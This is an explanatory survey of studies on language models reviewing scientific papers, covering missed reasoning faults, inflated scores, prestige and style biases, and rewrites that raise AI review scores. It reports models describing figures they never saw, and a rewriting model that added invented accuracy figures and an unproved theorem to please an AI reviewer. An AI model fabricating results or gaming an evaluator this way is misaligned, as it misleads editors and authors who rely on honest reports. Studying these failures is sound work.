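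## Plausible text taken for correct results

A language model reviewing a paper may accept a claim because it reads like a sound result, without working out whether the paper's evidence supports it. Researchers report results in familiar phrases, such as that a new method outperforms earlier ones, and the model's training data contains many such sentences. An invented reference can pass review in the same way, because it looks like a real one.

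A model that mistakes plausible text for correct results is hard to detect in ordinary reviewing. Most claims that read well in a competent paper also have support, so a reviewer who judged only the wording would usually be right. Comparing a model's reviews of good and bad papers doesn't help much, because bad papers are often badly written too, and the model may be scoring them low for the writing. A fair test has to change only the soundness of a paper and measure whether the review changes.

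### Breaking the reasoning and keeping the style

Dycke and Gurevych built such a test in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), which a leading computational linguistics journal published in 2026. They describe a paper's reasoning as a hierarchy in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support the findings that the paper offers as its contribution. A finding is sound only if every conclusion beneath it is sound and the conclusions together support it. The same rule applies to each conclusion and its results. They also assume that none of this support is redundant, so breaking one link is enough to make a finding unsound.

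Judging a paper's method takes knowledge of the field, but a reader can check mostly from the paper itself whether its conclusions and findings follow from its results. So when a model misses one that doesn't follow, a missing data file or an unread reference doesn't explain the error.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, mapped this hierarchy in each paper and then broke it in one of three places:

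- In a finding, it turned a correlation into a cause, reversed cause and effect, or removed the conditions on a claim. One system that had beaten two named groups of competitors now "outperforms all existing models".
- In a conclusion, it added a result that no experiment had produced. One paper reported a 5% gain in accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems, and the altered copy adds "an even greater improvement of 7%".
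- In a result, it weakened or negated what the researchers had measured, so that their conclusion no longer followed. In one table, a consistency score for ChatGPT dropped from 0.907 to 0.807.

Almost any edit can change a model's review, even one unrelated to the science, so Dycke and Gurevych also made neutral copies of each paper. They switched sentences between active and passive voice, swapped American and British spelling, added small language mistakes, or moved tables and captions to the end. If a reviewer responds to the reasoning, the unsound copies should change its reviews more than the neutral copies.

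The final set had 391 unsound and 540 neutral copies of 133 papers accepted at ACL, EMNLP, NeurIPS and ICLR. Twelve systems reviewed them. Nine were general models, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, given either a generic prompt or the conference's guidelines. Two, Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer, had been trained on peer reviews. The last, TreeReviewer, divides the work among several copies of a model.

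Dycke and Gurevych compared the review of each altered copy with the same system's review of the original on three measures: the number of comments about the research logic, the share of positive statements, and the overall score.

### Reviews that hardly changed

None of the twelve systems responded significantly more to broken reasoning than to neutral edits, on any of the three measures. To compare the systems, Dycke and Gurevych calculated

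z = |average change for unsound copies − average change for neutral copies| / standard deviation of the changes for neutral copies

and averaged it over the three measures. Reviewer2 had the highest value, 0.126, and DeepSeek-V3 with the generic prompt had the lowest, 0.018. GPT-4.1 scored 0.078, so breaking the reasoning shifted its reviews by about 8% of the spread that harmless edits produce. If the changes follow bell curves of equal width, someone who saw the change for one unsound copy and one neutral copy could tell which was which only about 52% of the time.

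Dycke and Gurevych also checked that their measures could detect when a reviewer notices a planted fault. They built an artificial reviewer that paraphrased an existing review and, for unsound copies only, added a comment on the fault and lowered the score. Its z was 1.70, which corresponds to telling the copies apart about 89% of the time.

This check is a little too easy, though. The artificial reviewer wrote nearly the same review every time, whereas the real systems' reviews varied a lot. After a neutral edit, the old and new reviews from most systems had only between 27% and 57% of their statements in common. A small response to the reasoning could get lost in that noise. If the copies count as independent and vary equally, the standard error of the difference is

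√(1/391 + 1/540) ≈ 0.07

of the spread. An effect of a tenth of the spread could easily have gone unnoticed, but an effect of a third would be five standard errors and would almost certainly have shown up. The experiment therefore rules out a strong response to broken reasoning, but it can't show that there was none.

The measures can also miss cases where a model finds the planted fault. If the model replaced a complaint about the experiments with a correct complaint about the fault, the number of comments, the share of praise and the score could all stay the same.

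Some of the edits are debatable too. Human annotators judged that 90% of the edits they checked damaged the paper's soundness, but they agreed with one another only weakly on that question. Inserting the word "significant", for example, creates a false statistical claim only if the reader takes the word in its statistical sense. No human reviewers read the same pairs of papers, so the study can't show how much an expert's review would have changed. A busy expert might also fail to question "outperforms all existing models".

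The result seems to conflict with studies in which models find a substantial share of planted errors. Zhang and Abernethy reported in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* that GPT-4o-mini found around 40% of errors. Dycke and Gurevych suggest that such tests partly measure memory. A model can recognize a wrong version of a standard formula because the right version appears thousands of times in its training data, but it has no memorized correct version to compare with an unsupported conclusion, which reads like any other conclusion.

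### The same score for strong and weak papers

A reviewer that judged papers by how plausible they sound would probably give every competent-looking paper about the same score. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Emad Alharbi of the University of Tabuk found nearly that with Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, two models with downloadable weights that can read both text and images. The models reviewed 165 submissions to ICLR 2026, mostly in equal groups of clear accepts, borderline papers and clear rejects, and scored them from 1 to 10.

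Human reviewers gave the clear rejects an average of 3.4, the borderline papers 5.4 and the clear accepts 6.8. When the models received only the text, their averages were between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group, so their scores were almost no help in telling the clear rejects from the clear accepts.

The comparison is fairest for the rejected papers. The models read the public PDFs, and for a rejected paper this is the version that the human reviewers saw. For an accepted paper, it is normally the final version, which the authors may have improved after the reviews. The models gave the rejected papers scores more than three points higher than the human reviewers did.

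Alharbi also had Qwen act as editor, giving it the full manuscript and a review from each model. Its decisions matched the conference's in 60.6% of cases. A rule that accepted every paper with an average model score of at least 6 did just as well, so having Qwen read the manuscript and reviews did not improve agreement with the conference over using the scores alone.

Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 of the manuscripts, after checking that a reader could detect each one. Given an ordinary request for a review, the models found 12.1% of them. The table gives the percentage each model found, with and without the paper's figures, for three kinds of error and overall.

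| Planted error | Pixtral, text only | Pixtral, with figures | Qwen, text only | Qwen, with figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistical claim | 67 | 71 | 28 | 17 |
| Contradictory number | 36 | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| Reversed trend | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 145 errors | 18 | 14 | 11 | 6 |

The differences between the kinds of error fit the idea that these models judge a claim by how it reads. One invalid statistical claim is that a method "significantly outperforms the baseline (p = 0.08)". A reader can see the error in the sentence itself, because by the usual convention a result is significant only if p is below 0.05. Neither model caught any of the reversed trends, which a reader can find only by checking the tables. For example, "Accuracy degrades with depth" is an ordinary finding, but the tables show that accuracy improves.

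Detection unexpectedly fell and scores rose when the models were given the figures. Qwen's average scores went up by 0.5 to 0.9 points and Pixtral's by 0.1 to 0.2. It isn't clear why, but the images may have drawn the models' attention away from the text, or figures may make a paper look more finished. Neither model reliably checked statements about a figure against the figure itself.

In about half of the text-only reviews, the models described figures they had not received, although the instructions on the review form were to write "not assessable" in that case. Papers often discuss their figures in the text, so a model can write a believable comment about a graph without receiving it. An author who got such a comment would have no reason to doubt it.

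Both models are well behind current ones, and GPT-5.5 did far better on Zubeldia and colleagues' preprints, so Alharbi's detection rates are weak evidence of what a leading model would find today.

### Finding a fault without acting on it

A model that notices a fault may still give the paper a good score. Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, measured this with three recent Anthropic models (Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) on 60 preprints that appeared after the models' training ended. They made three altered versions of each paper. In the first, they changed five numbers in the prose to contradict the rest of the paper. In the second, they deleted the same five numbers, and in the third, they removed the experiments section and every table. Each review gave a score from 0 to 100.

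When the paper contained five wrong numbers, more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of them, and the score fell by less than 3.5 points. For Haiku and Sonnet, that drop is smaller than the typical difference between two reviews of the same unchanged paper. For Opus, it is about a point larger than that difference.

Nguyen and Bagci also counted wrong numbers quoted in a review's summary, which may just repeat what the paper claims, so a review that quoted a wrong number may not have noticed the error. A small penalty may also be reasonable, because if the tables still hold the right values, the author can correct five numbers in a few minutes. An experienced referee might ask for that without changing the recommendation.

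That defence doesn't work for the papers without any evidence. Removing the experiments and all the tables lowered scores by about 6 points out of 100 with Opus and about 2.5 with Sonnet, and didn't lower them with Haiku, the smallest model. The remaining text was mostly a description of a method and claims about how well it works.

In a pilot, a model that saw the clean and altered versions of a paper side by side preferred the clean one in most pairs. A reviewer with a single manuscript cannot make this comparison.

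In an ordinary review, the model writes the score as more text, and nothing forces the score to follow from the criticisms. Conference reviews very often list weaknesses and still give a moderate or favourable score, so the model's review can fit this pattern whether the weaknesses are fatal or trivial.

A comparison in *PRISM* (2026) suggests the same disconnection. Human reviews listed significantly more critical flaws for rejected papers than for accepted ones, while model reviews showed no significant difference. Some models also routinely endorse papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) counted phrases such as "highly recommend" and "significant contribution" in reviews of ICLR papers. They appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, although the prompt had not required a recommendation, compared with 16 of 50 by a GPT model and 44 of 192 by human reviewers.

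Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *BadScientist* that even after raising doubts about a fabricated paper's integrity, models often gave it a score high enough for acceptance.

This matters when an AI agent writes a paper and revises it to please an AI reviewer. In another of Nguyen and Bagci's experiments, an agent revised papers that each contained up to six planted errors. About three errors per paper remained when nothing checked the numbers, and none remained when an automatic check ran after each edit. A fresh reviewer gave both sets of papers the same average score, 27.0 out of 100, so keeping only the revisions that raised the score would hardly have favored correcting the errors.

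However, a high score can be correct even when a paper has a real fault. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) describes an automatic scoring system that marked some strong papers down for real faults. Human reviewers had often raised the same faults, but the conference still accepted the papers for oral presentation. One human reviewer called a paper's theory "a bit specious" and gave it a 10, presumably because the contribution was worth having without the theory. A reviewer has to decide whether the main claim holds despite the fault, which can't be done by counting faults.

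### What newer models and better prompts change

Not all language models give flat, inflated scores. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B scored ICLR 2025 papers 1.81 points above the human average, while the newer GPT-5.4 scored them 0.54 points below it. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 papers from the same conference Alharbi used. Each model's median score was two points higher for accepted papers than for rejected ones.

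So these models' scores contain some information about which papers the conference accepted, but they don't show that the models checked whether the evidence supports the claims. Accepted papers probably also have clearer writing and more experiments, which could account for much of the two-point gap. If the models read the public PDFs of the accepted papers, some of the gap may also come from improvements made after review. Separating these explanations would take pairs of papers that differ only in soundness. The closest test to this on current models is Nguyen and Bagci's, in which the scores barely changed.

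Asking models to check a paper helps them find errors. When Alharbi instructed the models to verify the paper by comparing numbers in the abstract with the tables and claims about figures with the images, detection rose from 12.1% to 22.2%. Zubeldia and colleagues found that such prompts also help newer models. But the models still did not report 78% of the errors in Alharbi's test, and an instruction to look for errors gives no guidance on how much each one should count against the paper.

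A prompt or a training method can also focus a model on soundness alone. In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) define a paper as sound if accurate and convincing evidence supports its claims, whether or not it is interesting or clear. They collected serious concerns about the soundness of ICLR submissions from human and AI reviews, then tested how many of these each model would raise. Claude Opus 5 raised 74% of them according to one grading model and 54% according to another. The systems that Dycke and Gurevych tested were far less sensitive to soundness, although the concerns in *PaperCritic* were about real papers rather than planted faults.

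However, only 27% to 29% of the points Claude Opus 5 raised were both correct and serious enough to threaten a main claim. A model that lowered a paper's score for every such objection would mostly be lowering scores for faults that the papers don't have or that don't matter. Ryu and colleagues then trained a much smaller model with a reward for raising correct, serious concerns and for covering the known ones. Of the points it raised, 47% were correct and serious, and it covered 51% of the known concerns. More than half of its objections would still mislead an editor who acted on them without checking.

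## Preference for polished writing and conventional research

Some models give a paper nearly the same score after its experiments are removed, so their scores must depend largely on other things. They may give higher scores to a certain style of writing, in which case rewriting a paper in that style would raise its score even if the science stayed the same. They may also favor a certain kind of research. A sound paper that breaks with the conventions of its field, or reports that something does not work, would then score lower however well written it is.

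An author can change the writing in an afternoon, but changing the kind of research requires a different study. The evidence for a preference for polished writing is also stronger than the evidence for a preference for conventional research, because an experimenter can rewrite a paper and compare the scores but can't make a conventional study original while keeping everything else the same.

### Invented research against real research

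*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference that received both human-written and model-written papers. The human-written papers were 100 ICLR submissions, ten on each of ten topics. For each one, a program built on two DeepSeek models took the paper's keywords, searched the literature, chose an idea, planned experiments and wrote a paper in the conference's format. A single model then played the three referees, the authors who answered them and the committee member who summed up. Papers needed an average score of at least 6 out of 10 to be accepted.

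The current version of the study repeats the reviewing with three recent models.

| Reviewer | Mean score: human papers | Mean score: model-written papers | Accepted: human papers | Accepted: model-written papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

All three reviewer models scored the model-written papers higher, by 0.14 to 0.33 points. Even small gaps can greatly affect acceptance when many scores lie close to the threshold. Gemini's gap was 0.14 points, but its acceptance rates differed by 24 percentage points. GPT-5.5 had the largest score gap, although DeepSeek models had written the papers, so a model's preference for its own output can't be the main explanation.

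Before the simulation, Li and colleagues checked the reviewers against human decisions on 100 other ICLR submissions, half of them accepted. GPT-5.5 matched the conference's decision on 80% of the papers, Gemini-3.1-Pro on 78% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 66%, where guessing would give 50%. The models' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.53, 0.59 and 0.40, respectively. This was a fairly easy test, because the rejected papers all had human scores of 4 or less and the accepted ones 6 or more. The 59 rejected papers in the simulation averaged 4.68, which means many fell between 4 and 6, the range the check left out. The reviewers can evidently tell good papers from bad ones to some extent, but the check doesn't show that they can rank papers near the borderline.

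The program that wrote the papers predicted the results of its experiments without running them and reported the predictions as findings. Anyone who knew this would reject all the papers, so a reviewer that scores them above real research has failed in an important way, even if nothing in the text shows that the results were invented.

But the invented results also make the comparison a poor test of writing style. Li and colleagues capped each predicted improvement at the gain reported in the matching human paper, so the reviewers weren't just rewarding bigger numbers. The invented results are still tidier than real ones, in which a method often helps on four datasets and hurts on the fifth. The two papers in a pair also share only a topic and keywords, so they differ in their ideas and methods as well as their prose. Any of these differences could have raised the scores.

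People did not share the reviewers' preference in the small sample that Li and colleagues tested. Thirteen annotators with graduate training in computer science compared 15 of the pairs without knowing who had written which paper. Two annotators judged each pair. They preferred the human paper in 17 of the 30 judgments (56.7%) and the model-written one in 10 (33.3%), and called the other three ties. If annotators had no real preference and judged independently, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time, so the result is weak evidence that people prefer the human papers.

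The 15 pairs were also the ones in which the model-written paper had the largest lead, about 0.8 points on average. This selection exaggerates how often the reviewers and people disagree, since an extreme lead is partly luck and the other 85 pairs would probably show less disagreement. But it doesn't explain why people leaned towards the human papers, because if the scores contain any information about quality, the model-written paper had the best chance of being better in these pairs. The check supports only the narrow conclusion that even a large lead for a model-written paper is no sign that people would find it better.

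### Rewriting a paper to raise its score

A better test of writing style keeps the research fixed. Li and colleagues told a model to rewrite human-written papers paragraph by paragraph without changing the content, including the results. Scores rose as the model rewrote more of each paper. With 40% rewritten, the average score had risen from 5.69 to 5.94, just short of the acceptance line, so a paper that started slightly above average would have crossed it.

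This removes the main problems of the first comparison, because the idea and the results stay the same. But the rewritten papers may have been better, since a clearer explanation of a method is a real improvement, and a human referee might have raised the score too. The test also doesn't show which features of the prose the reviewers respond to. The model-written papers had shorter sentences and a more varied vocabulary, with distinct words making up 43% of the text compared with 26% in the human papers. Some of that difference in vocabulary may be due to length, because the model-written papers were shorter and the share of distinct words falls as a text gets longer.

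Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, tested whether a language model could raise a paper's AI review score by rewriting it. They gave a GPT model the full source and an AI review of each of 60 random ICLR 2026 submissions, and told it to aim for a perfect score. The model ran no experiments, and a rewrite cost about $0.25. Across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewing model, the average score rose by 0.45 points on a 1-to-10 scale. The GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, perhaps because a GPT model had done the rewriting.

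Baumann and colleagues call this "paper laundering" and attribute the gain mainly to style. In an average paper, the rewriter added about 52 hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", and removed 29. It also added about 34 words of emphasis, such as "strong" and "robust", and removed 23. But when they read five of the papers that had gained at least a point, they also found changes of substance, including a new section with invented accuracy figures for different settings in one paper and a new theorem with no proof in another. One of the four prompts also told the rewriter to try to manipulate the reviewer. The 0.45 points therefore measure how easily a rewrite can raise a score by any means, and only part of the gain comes from polish. This is a more serious problem for an editor than a preference for confident prose, because some of the gain came from fabrication.

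Models don't always give higher scores to model-like prose. When King and Worthington had Claude rewrite human referee reports in its own style without changing the arguments, the reports scored slightly lower. Papers and referee reports are different kinds of text, so this result and the gain found for rewritten papers may both be right. But the difference is a reason to suspect that some of that gain comes from changes in content.

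Revising a paper on a model's advice can raise its score without fixing the problems raised in the model's review. Li and colleagues revised papers that had scored below 6 with all three reviewers, and the human papers gained 0.26 to 0.30 points. Some of that gain is probably due to selection, since papers chosen for low scores tend to score higher the second time even if unchanged. For 22 of the revised papers, annotators then examined criticisms that had disappeared from the second round of reviews. Of the 174 that could be answered without new work, the revisions had addressed 81 (47%). The problems behind the other 93 remained, so an author who revises until the criticisms stop may have fixed fewer than half of them.

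Rewriting also makes papers more alike. Baumann and colleagues found that the average similarity between the abstracts and introductions of different papers rose from 0.497 to 0.529 after the rewrites. If authors learn that one style scores well, more of them will use it, whether or not it suits their research.

### Papers about limitations and failures

Some human papers in the simulation still scored low after several rounds of revision. Li and colleagues noticed that most of these papers exposed a problem instead of proposing a method. The papers diagnosed failures of language models, audited models for unfair treatment of social groups, or studied prompts that make a model break its safety rules. With GPT-5.5 as the reviewer, they averaged 5.00 at the start and 4.75 after five revisions. The conference's own reviewers had given them average scores between 4.5 and 6.5, and the conference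 had accepted several.

Li and colleagues tested the pattern by pairing each paper about limitations or risks with a method paper that human reviewers had given the same score. GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro both scored the papers about limitations or risks 0.48 points lower than the method papers, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored them 0.31 points lower.

Matching on human scores is a good way to separate a preference from a judgment of quality, because if the papers about limitations were simply weaker, their human scores should be lower too. But human reviewers may also undervalue such papers, in which case the gap shows only how much more the models undervalue them. The gap may also be somewhat too large if the test included the papers that first suggested the pattern, since any low scores they received by chance would be counted twice.

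A sample review from the simulation suggests how the lower scores arise. The reviewed paper measured social bias in language models that make predictions from tables of data. It also found limits in the existing remedies it tested. One simulated referee objected that the paper proposed no new techniques for reducing bias, an objection that would apply to almost any paper meant to establish that a problem exists. Another called the contribution incremental because it mostly confirmed known biases in a new setting, and gave the paper a 4.

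Wording may matter as well as subject. Human-written papers with more negative words in the abstract tended to get lower scores. In model-written papers, scores rose with the number of negative words, but the abstracts stayed positive in tone regardless. Perhaps a paper can discuss a failure without penalty if it presents it positively. A preference for a kind of research would then be hard to separate from a preference for a style of writing, though these findings are only correlations. Li and colleagues suspect the cause is the training that makes models helpful and agreeable, but they did not test this.

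Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, offers another explanation. Models learn about science largely from published papers, which mostly report success. Lee cites an analysis of more than 4,600 papers in which the share with positive results passed 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005. Much of this comes from selection. In one comparison of psychology papers, 96% of ordinary papers had positive results, but only 44% of Registered Reports did. Journals agree to publish Registered Reports before the results are known, so a disappointing result can't prevent publication.

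A model that has learned from such a record might expect most experiments to work. It might then believe an implausible success, or assume that a well-run study with a negative result went wrong. Lee argues mainly for the first effect and predicts that giving models structured records of failure would help them detect flawed methods. Nobody has tested this prediction. One experiment Lee proposes would ask models to predict the outcomes of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from the information available at the start, and count how often they predict success for trials that failed. Even if the models proved too optimistic in this experiment, they could still judge negative papers fairly.

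### Whether model scores track originality

In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) compared GPT-4o's judgments of finance papers with the papers' later publication in journals. They gave the model papers from two sets of leading finance meetings held in 2024, with a three-sentence prompt of the kind a busy referee might write. GPT-4o scored each paper for originality, significance, correctness and exposition (clarity of explanation), and gave it an overall score. Lu and colleagues averaged four runs per paper and found that 18 of the 276 papers appeared in the top three finance journals within two years.

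Papers with an overall score one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to appear there, after allowing for the authors' standing. The scores did not seem to depend on memorized outcomes. All the papers appeared after the model's training data ended, and when asked directly whether they had been published, it answered for 90% of them that it did not know.

The four judgments differed in how well they predicted publication. In the statistical model that Lu and colleagues used, a coefficient of *b* means that a rise of one standard deviation in the score multiplies the odds of publication by *e* to the power *b*. The coefficients give:

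- correctness: e^0.691 ≈ 2.0
- exposition: e^0.667 ≈ 1.9
- originality: e^−0.069 ≈ 0.93
- significance: e^−0.141 ≈ 0.87

Papers that the model scored higher for correctness or clarity had about double the odds of being chosen by the editors. Higher scores for originality or significance made no detectable difference. The model's overall score correlated with all four scores, so it tended to be higher for papers the model rated as original, even though those ratings had no visible connection with the editors' choices.

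These estimates are rough, though, because the sample has only 18 published papers. The figure for originality is compatible with a change in the odds from a 38% fall to a 41% rise. If the estimates for correctness and originality are independent, they differ by about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Lu and colleagues repeated the test on 41 accounting papers, but only five were published, so the positive coefficient for originality (0.90) is too uncertain to count as a finding. In finance, GPT-5 gave the same general pattern as GPT-4o. The evidence that correctness scores contain information is therefore stronger than the evidence that originality scores contain none.

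The test also assumes that the journals reward originality. Lu and colleagues cite a guide for referees in which three finance professors write that most submissions are correct and that decisions often depend on importance. If editors in practice prefer clear and careful papers on familiar questions, even a perfect judge of originality would fail to predict their choices. When the model read the guide before scoring, its scores for originality and significance remained uninformative, and its overall score stopped predicting publication.

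Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) got a more favourable result with economics papers. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, they had four models rate 1,000 anonymised articles from 100 ranked journals. Gemma 3 27B, a downloadable Google model, gave clearly higher originality ratings to articles from better journals, while the ratings by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B hardly varied. The wider range of papers probably explains much of the contrast with finance. It is easier to tell articles in the best economics journal from those in the hundredth than to pick 18 winners among papers that selective conferences have already chosen. The articles had also been peer reviewed and edited, so those from better journals may simply have been more polished.

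#### Praise for novelty, little criticism of its absence

Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*, compared reviews by eight models with the points that had mattered in the human decisions on nearly 700 rejected ICLR papers. The models often listed novelty as a strength but rarely listed a lack of it as a weakness, whereas people did both. All eight models showed this pattern, regardless of size, including those that reason before they answer.

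A reviewer like this can put original work at a disadvantage without marking it down for being original. If a paper loses nothing for repeating earlier research, it can get full marks for careful experiments on a safe question. The models in this study are old, and Shin and colleagues compared only the categories of criticism, so they can't show whether any particular complaint about novelty was right. But Clanuwat reports that human reviewers still criticise novelty more heavily than newer models such as GPT-5.1.

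Language models may neglect novelty partly because a model reading one paper has nothing to compare it with. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that extracts a paper's claims, retrieves related work and compares the two. On 182 ICLR submissions, it agreed with the human reviewers' conclusions about novelty 75.3% of the time, well ahead of the other automatic systems tested. At least some of the neglect therefore seems to come from how people use the models rather than from a fixed preference for conventional research.

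#### Scores against later influence

Another approach is to wait and see what a paper does to its field. Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, compared the ratings of nine downloadable models, and those of human reviewers, with measures taken years after publication. One was the disruption index, which in its usual form is

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R).

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of the works in its reference list, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the earlier works. D is near 1 for a paper that replaces what came before it, and near −1 for a paper that later researchers always cite together with its predecessors.

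Human scores had a correlation of −0.09 with disruption. The correlation for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, was −0.21, the strongest of the nine models. Both people and models therefore tended to give disruptive papers lower scores, and gpt-oss-120b did so more than people did. Both effects are small, with disruption accounting for about 4% of the variation in gpt-oss-120b's scores.

The models also gave slightly higher scores to papers that combined sources in conventional ways (correlations of about 0.05 to 0.15), whereas people gave such papers slightly lower scores (−0.13). The correlations between scores and novelty were about 0.04 to 0.10 for most of the models and −0.10 for people, but the standard measure of novelty gives *lower* values to more unusual combinations of sources. If Akella and colleagues used those values unchanged, the models slightly preferred less novel papers, which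 would agree with the result on conventional combinations.

The same model's ratings correlated better with citations after five years than human ratings did, at 0.21 compared with 0.14. This result is less impressive than it sounds because papers that old, and discussions of them, could have been in the model's training data, whereas human reviewers judged the papers before anyone knew whether they would become well known.

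### Famous authors and institutions

A reviewer that favours conventional research may also favour established authors and institutions. Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 330 economics papers and changed only the author's name or institution. Each paper appeared anonymously, under 20 different names and under six institutions, and four small or mid-sized models rated every version on a scale from 1 to 6.

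GPT-4o mini rated a paper 0.39 points higher when it carried the name of one of five leading male economists than when it was anonymous. That is more than the rating difference between an article from a top-25 journal and one from a journal ranked 51st to 75th. Gemma and LLaMA also rated papers with famous names higher, but Claude 3.5 Haiku did not. GPT-4o mini, Gemma and LLaMA gave leading female economists a smaller advantage than leading men. Randomly generated names made no difference. All four models gave higher ratings to papers from MIT and Harvard.

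Alharbi found that author affiliation had no significant effect on review scores or the detection of planted errors in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, in which two models reviewed machine learning papers with and without such errors. Qwen's average score was 7.43 for anonymous papers, 7.44 for papers with authors from highly ranked institutions and 7.38 for papers with authors from obscure ones. Pixtral's averages were 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08.

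Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Alharbi varied institutions, so the test had no counterpart to the star economists. This can be at most part of the explanation, because MIT and Harvard had an effect in economics even without a famous author. The obscure institutions in Alharbi's test were also fictitious, and a model may have no associations with a university that doesn't exist. That could explain why the low-prestige papers weren't penalized, but not why the high-prestige papers got no advantage.

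It may matter more that Qwen and Pixtral gave almost the same text-only scores to papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected and clearly accepted. A score that hardly responds to a paper's quality may not respond to the authors' address either, so the null result is weak evidence that a model whose scores do vary would ignore the address. The instructions also differed. The economics prompt told the model to act as a reviewer for "one of the most prestigious and highly selective" journals in the field, which may have drawn attention to status. Finding out which of these differences matters would require running both sets of models on both sets of papers.

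Human reviewers also favour well-known authors. In a 2022 experiment by Huber and colleagues, which Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe, reviewers of a finance manuscript saw the name of a Nobel laureate, the name of a little-known co-author or no name. The share who recommended rejection was 23% for the laureate, 65% for the little-known author and 48% for the anonymous version. The size of this effect isn't comparable with that of the effect in models, although it looks much larger, because the two experiments used different papers and scales. An editor who uses a model can delete the names and affiliations before uploading a paper. This is the easiest remedy for any bias in this section, although a well-known preprint may still be recognisable.

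### Telling a preference from a judgment of quality

A defender of model reviewers could accept most of these findings but deny that they reveal a fault. Human reviewers also resist unorthodox work, as the lower scores for disruptive papers suggest, and journals have rejected papers that later became classics. A model that learned from human judgments and makes similar mistakes is no worse than the people it would assist. Clear writing may also be a sign of care, since authors who explain their method well have often thought it through. In the finance study, the exposition score predicted publication about as well as the correctness score did.

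Good prose was better evidence of a careful author when it took effort to write. Once a model can polish any manuscript for a quarter of a dollar, prose no longer helps a reviewer tell careful authors from careless ones. To the objection that human reviewers are prejudiced too, Baumann and colleagues reply that the errors of many different reviewers partly cancel out, whereas a preference built into one widely used model biases every review in the same direction. An author whose unusual paper is rejected may find a more sympathetic human referee at a second journal, but a different outcome is less likely if both journals use the same model.

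A preference is a bias only if it remains when quality is equal, and simple comparisons of averages can't establish this. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) show how such a comparison can mislead. They used word frequencies to estimate which ICLR papers and reviews contained a substantial amount of model-generated text. For papers without it, model-assisted reviews averaged 5.37 and human reviews 5.12, a difference of 0.25. For model-assisted papers, the averages were 4.78 and 4.15, a difference of 0.63. Reviewers who used a model therefore seemed to favor authors who had done the same by 0.38 points. Controlling for subject area barely changed this figure.

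The extra leniency of model-assisted reviews towards model-assisted papers disappeared after controlling for paper quality. Model-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers of every kind, and a larger share of the model-assisted papers were weak. Sharma and colleagues also compared human and model-assisted reviews of the same paper, using 10,945 papers that had received both. This holds quality fixed within each comparison, but if leniency depends on quality, the gap between the two kinds of review will still differ between model-assisted and other papers unless the researcher compares papers of similar quality.

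Leniency towards weak papers can't easily explain the result of *LLM-REVal*, however. A reviewer that compresses its scores narrows the gap between a good paper and a bad one, but doesn't rank the bad one higher. If the model-written papers in that study were weaker on average, the reviewers must have been responding to something else in them, such as the prose or the tidy invented results.

The most informative test of the preference for polished writing would have a model rewrite a random set of papers, with a strict check that no claim or number changes. Models and specialists would then score both versions without knowing which is which. If only the models' scores rise, the models are responding to something that doesn't help expert readers. If both groups' scores rise equally, the rewriting has probably improved the papers. The rewriting studies so far have scores only from models.

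Researchers can already test cleanly for prestige bias by assigning names at random, because the name changes nothing in the research. Prejudice against originality is much harder to test. Researchers can match papers on human scores, as in the comparison of papers about limitations, but those scores may reflect the same prejudice. Later influence is a more independent standard if the models rate the papers before the outcome is known. A test that started with this year's submissions would need about five years to collect the citation data.

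## What makes a second check independent

When an editor distrusts an AI review, a second one helps only if it catches errors that the first missed. Two checks are independent if the second is no more likely to miss the errors that the first missed than to miss any others.

Independence in this sense is a matter of degree, and it depends only on which errors each check misses. An editor might get a second review by starting a new conversation, rewording the prompt, telling the model to act as a hostile statistician, or switching to another company's model. Any of these steps may change which errors the review misses, but none is guaranteed to. For example, telling the same model to act as a statistician doesn't add to its knowledge of statistics.

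### The chance that both reviewers miss an error

Call the two reviewers' miss rates q₁ and q₂, so that a reviewer with a detection rate of 60% has a miss rate of 0.4. If the misses are independent, the chance that both reviewers miss an error is q₁ × q₂. Otherwise the calculation also needs the correlation between the misses, φ (phi), which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when both reviewers miss exactly the same errors:

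P(both miss) = q₁q₂ + φ√(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂)).

The second term measures how much more often both reviewers miss the same error than they would by chance. If each reviewer catches 60% of the errors, the formula reduces to 0.16 + 0.24φ.

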